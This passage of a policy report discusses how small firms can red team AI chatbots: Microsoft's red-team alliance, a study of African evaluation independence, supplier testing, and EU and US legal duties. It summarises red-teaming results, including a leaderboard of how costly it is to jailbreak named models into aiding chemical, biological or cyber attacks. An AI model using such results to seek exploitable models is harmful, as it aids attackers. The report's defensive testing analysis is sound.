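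Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. According to Siva Kumar, the alliance made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington's laboratory received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size. If all 18 received that much, Microsoft spent $450,000. Each gift would pay for 250 hours of testing at $100 an hour, or a little over a fifth of the cost of Ofcom's exercise for one harm.

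The alliance also has a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack, who can join Microsoft's red teaming. Siva Kumar mentions no testing of other companies' products, so a small firm can't apply for help. It may benefit later if the laboratories publish tests for neglected languages, or if it builds on a Microsoft model that the specialists have examined.

### Taking part without control

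A firm that joins a shared test may get a result but not the means to repeat it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in African research projects and in tests run jointly by government institutes. They searched for African evaluations of AI carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, found more than 200 candidate sources and selected 12 projects. Three researchers separately classified each project from public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion.

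The researchers distinguished control over design, which means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it, from control over infrastructure, which means holding the computing power, data, funding and access to the models. They then judged how far the African participants could choose their targets, run and repeat the tests, and publish without anyone else's approval.

| Who had control | Projects | Independence of African participants |
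|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and at least part of the design | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| African teams controlled the design but not the infrastructure | 5 | Partial in three; the other two ran no models |
| African teams controlled the design and at least part of the infrastructure | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

In the twelve cases, teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few for statistical analysis.

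To find out whether the cause was simply a lack of money in Africa, the researchers looked at three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, held between November 2024 and July 2025, and coded each of the ten members' roles. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the only African member, began by labelling and analysing replies in Kiswahili. In the last test, its researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the published reports, the leading institute ran them.

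Canada, a rich country, was in much the same position. It translated, labelled and analysed replies in Cantonese and Farsi, but the reports don't record it running a model. National income therefore doesn't fully explain who ran the models. The documents can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run them, and a report may leave out some of what a participant did.

The division of work may have affected the quality of the results. In the last test, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the graders. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors.

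Independence did not always require much money. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that the study rated as highly independent, used about 20 GPU-hours to evaluate speech recognition. On A100 chips at Google's price of $3.67 an hour, that would cost about $73. A South African team with the same rating had no outside funding and relied on volunteers. A Barcelona-led study of ultrasound software needed only one consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals that supplied the scans had no documented part in the study's design or analysis.

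A small firm can use the study's questions before it accepts free credits or a place in a shared test, although the study doesn't cover furniture shops. It should ask whether it can add its own risks, keep the prompts and the grader, and rerun the tests after the next update. Singapore's programme does fairly well by this standard, since the deployer chooses its tester and can have the work done on its own systems. Free credits do worse, because the firm loses its means of testing when they run out.

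### What a supplier's tests cover

For most deployers, the largest subsidy comes from the company that made the model, which pays for testing such as OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks. Deployers can reuse results about what the model knows and how well it refuses dangerous requests, as long as they use the same version with the same safeguards.

Suppliers' models differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak, so choosing a model is a safety decision. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK institute did find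 universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, but it had expert staff and unusual access. A deployer can read such a comparison in a few minutes and could not get the same information by testing its own product.

The supplier's test results can't cover what the deployer adds. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons from the Singaporean pilot. An application connects the model to a company's data and systems, which creates more places for something to go wrong, and the acceptable error rate depends on the use, so a hospital can tolerate fewer mistakes than a shop. In *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025), the foundation's director similarly says that the stakes rise when firms move beyond chatbots and personal productivity.

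For the furniture shop, the work might divide like this:

| Risk | What the supplier's tests can show | What the shop still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | How well the model refuses | A small sample, in case the shop's instructions have weakened the refusals |
| Manipulation by a customer | How often known attacks succeed | Bogus refunds under the shop's own rules |
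| Leaks of personal data | Whether the model tends to reveal private text | Whether one customer can see another's order |
| False information | General accuracy | Answers about delivery, returns and consumer law |
| A customer in distress | How the model responds to talk of self-harm | Whether the bot passes the conversation to a person |

The image models Snap used already had safeguards, but Snap paid for its own tests of self-harm and eating-disorder images because many of its users are young. This made sense because a supplier that tests for an average adult may accept outputs that would be wrong for a 14-year-old.

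The shop should note which model version and settings the supplier's results apply to, and check the note whenever it switches models, turns off a filter or fine-tunes the model.

### What the law asks

The main legal duty for adversarial testing falls on the makers of the most capable models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add others. The duty has applied since August 2025, with no exception for small companies.

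Few small companies reach that threshold. An A100 chip running at 40% of its top speed of 312 trillion calculations a second would take about 22 million hours to do 10^25 calculations. At Lambda's price of $1.99 an hour, that would cost about $44 million. Newer chips would do it for less, so a well-funded company with 20 employees could reach the threshold, but the furniture shop would not.

The duty usually doesn't apply to a developer that fine-tunes someone else's model either. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than about a third of the computing that went into the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

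The AI Act lets a provider choose between internal and external testers. But providers that sign the EU's code of practice, which helps them show that they comply, must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one they have already assessed. They are also exempt if they look early and can't find anyone suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are scarce, small developers are the most likely to need this exemption.

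The code's other provisions for small companies reduce the burden without removing the duty to test. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, can ask the EU's AI Office for support in arranging outside evaluation. They may also get simpler reporting requirements. The code doesn't promise them money, so the value of this help depends on what the AI Office offers.

American state laws rely more on company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

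| Law | Model threshold | Company threshold | Main duty related to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 calculations | None | Conduct and document adversarial testing |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 calculations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 calculations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework |

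Neither state requires a developer to hire outside red teamers. In California, a developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish basic information about a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. New York's legislature originally set its company threshold at $100 million in computing costs, but later amendments based it on revenue instead. A start-up that spends investors' money on a huge model before it has any sales could therefore exceed the original threshold but fall below the new one.

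None of these laws requires the furniture shop to red team its bot. The shop still has to obey consumer and data-protection law, so a court would care more about whether the bot misled a customer than whether anyone tested it.

### Should small developers be exempt?

The main argument for exemptions is that fixed costs burden small firms far more than large ones. Requiring the same tests from both could drive small firms out of business and leave customers with fewer suppliers. Assessors are also scarce, and testing minor products leaves them less time for models with hundreds of millions of users. One practical advantage of basing exemptions on revenue is that regulators can look it up.

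These arguments work well for products whose harm grows with the number of customers. If the furniture shop's bot gives wrong advice about returns, it can mislead only the people who use it. The arguments work badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user could do the harm, whatever the developer's revenue.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends at least a basic level of independent audit for all "frontier" general-purpose systems, whoever made them. It counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A start-up with 20 employees and no revenue would therefore need an audit if its model were good enough, while a large retailer with an ordinary chatbot would not.

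Capability is harder to measure than revenue, so lawmakers use training computation as a substitute. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so each year a larger number of capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Specialised models can fall below it too. For example, a small company's protein-design model might be trained with far fewer than 10^25 calculations and still raise serious biological risks. The EU's duty would also exclude such a model because it covers only general-purpose models.

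A company's size is also a poor guide to how careful it has been. The two models that failed in FAR.AI's comparison came from companies with enormous resources. A regulator that exempted small firms and trusted large ones would have misjudged at least those two.

It makes more sense to relieve small developers of paperwork and costs than of tests for dangerous capabilities. A regulator could let them file shorter reports, share assessors with other firms or receive subsidies, while still requiring them to find out what their models can do before release. The EU's code comes closest to this approach. Its weak point is the exception for developers that can't find an evaluator, which could let a company release a dangerous model without outside testing after a four-week search. Public money for assessors would make that exception less necessary.
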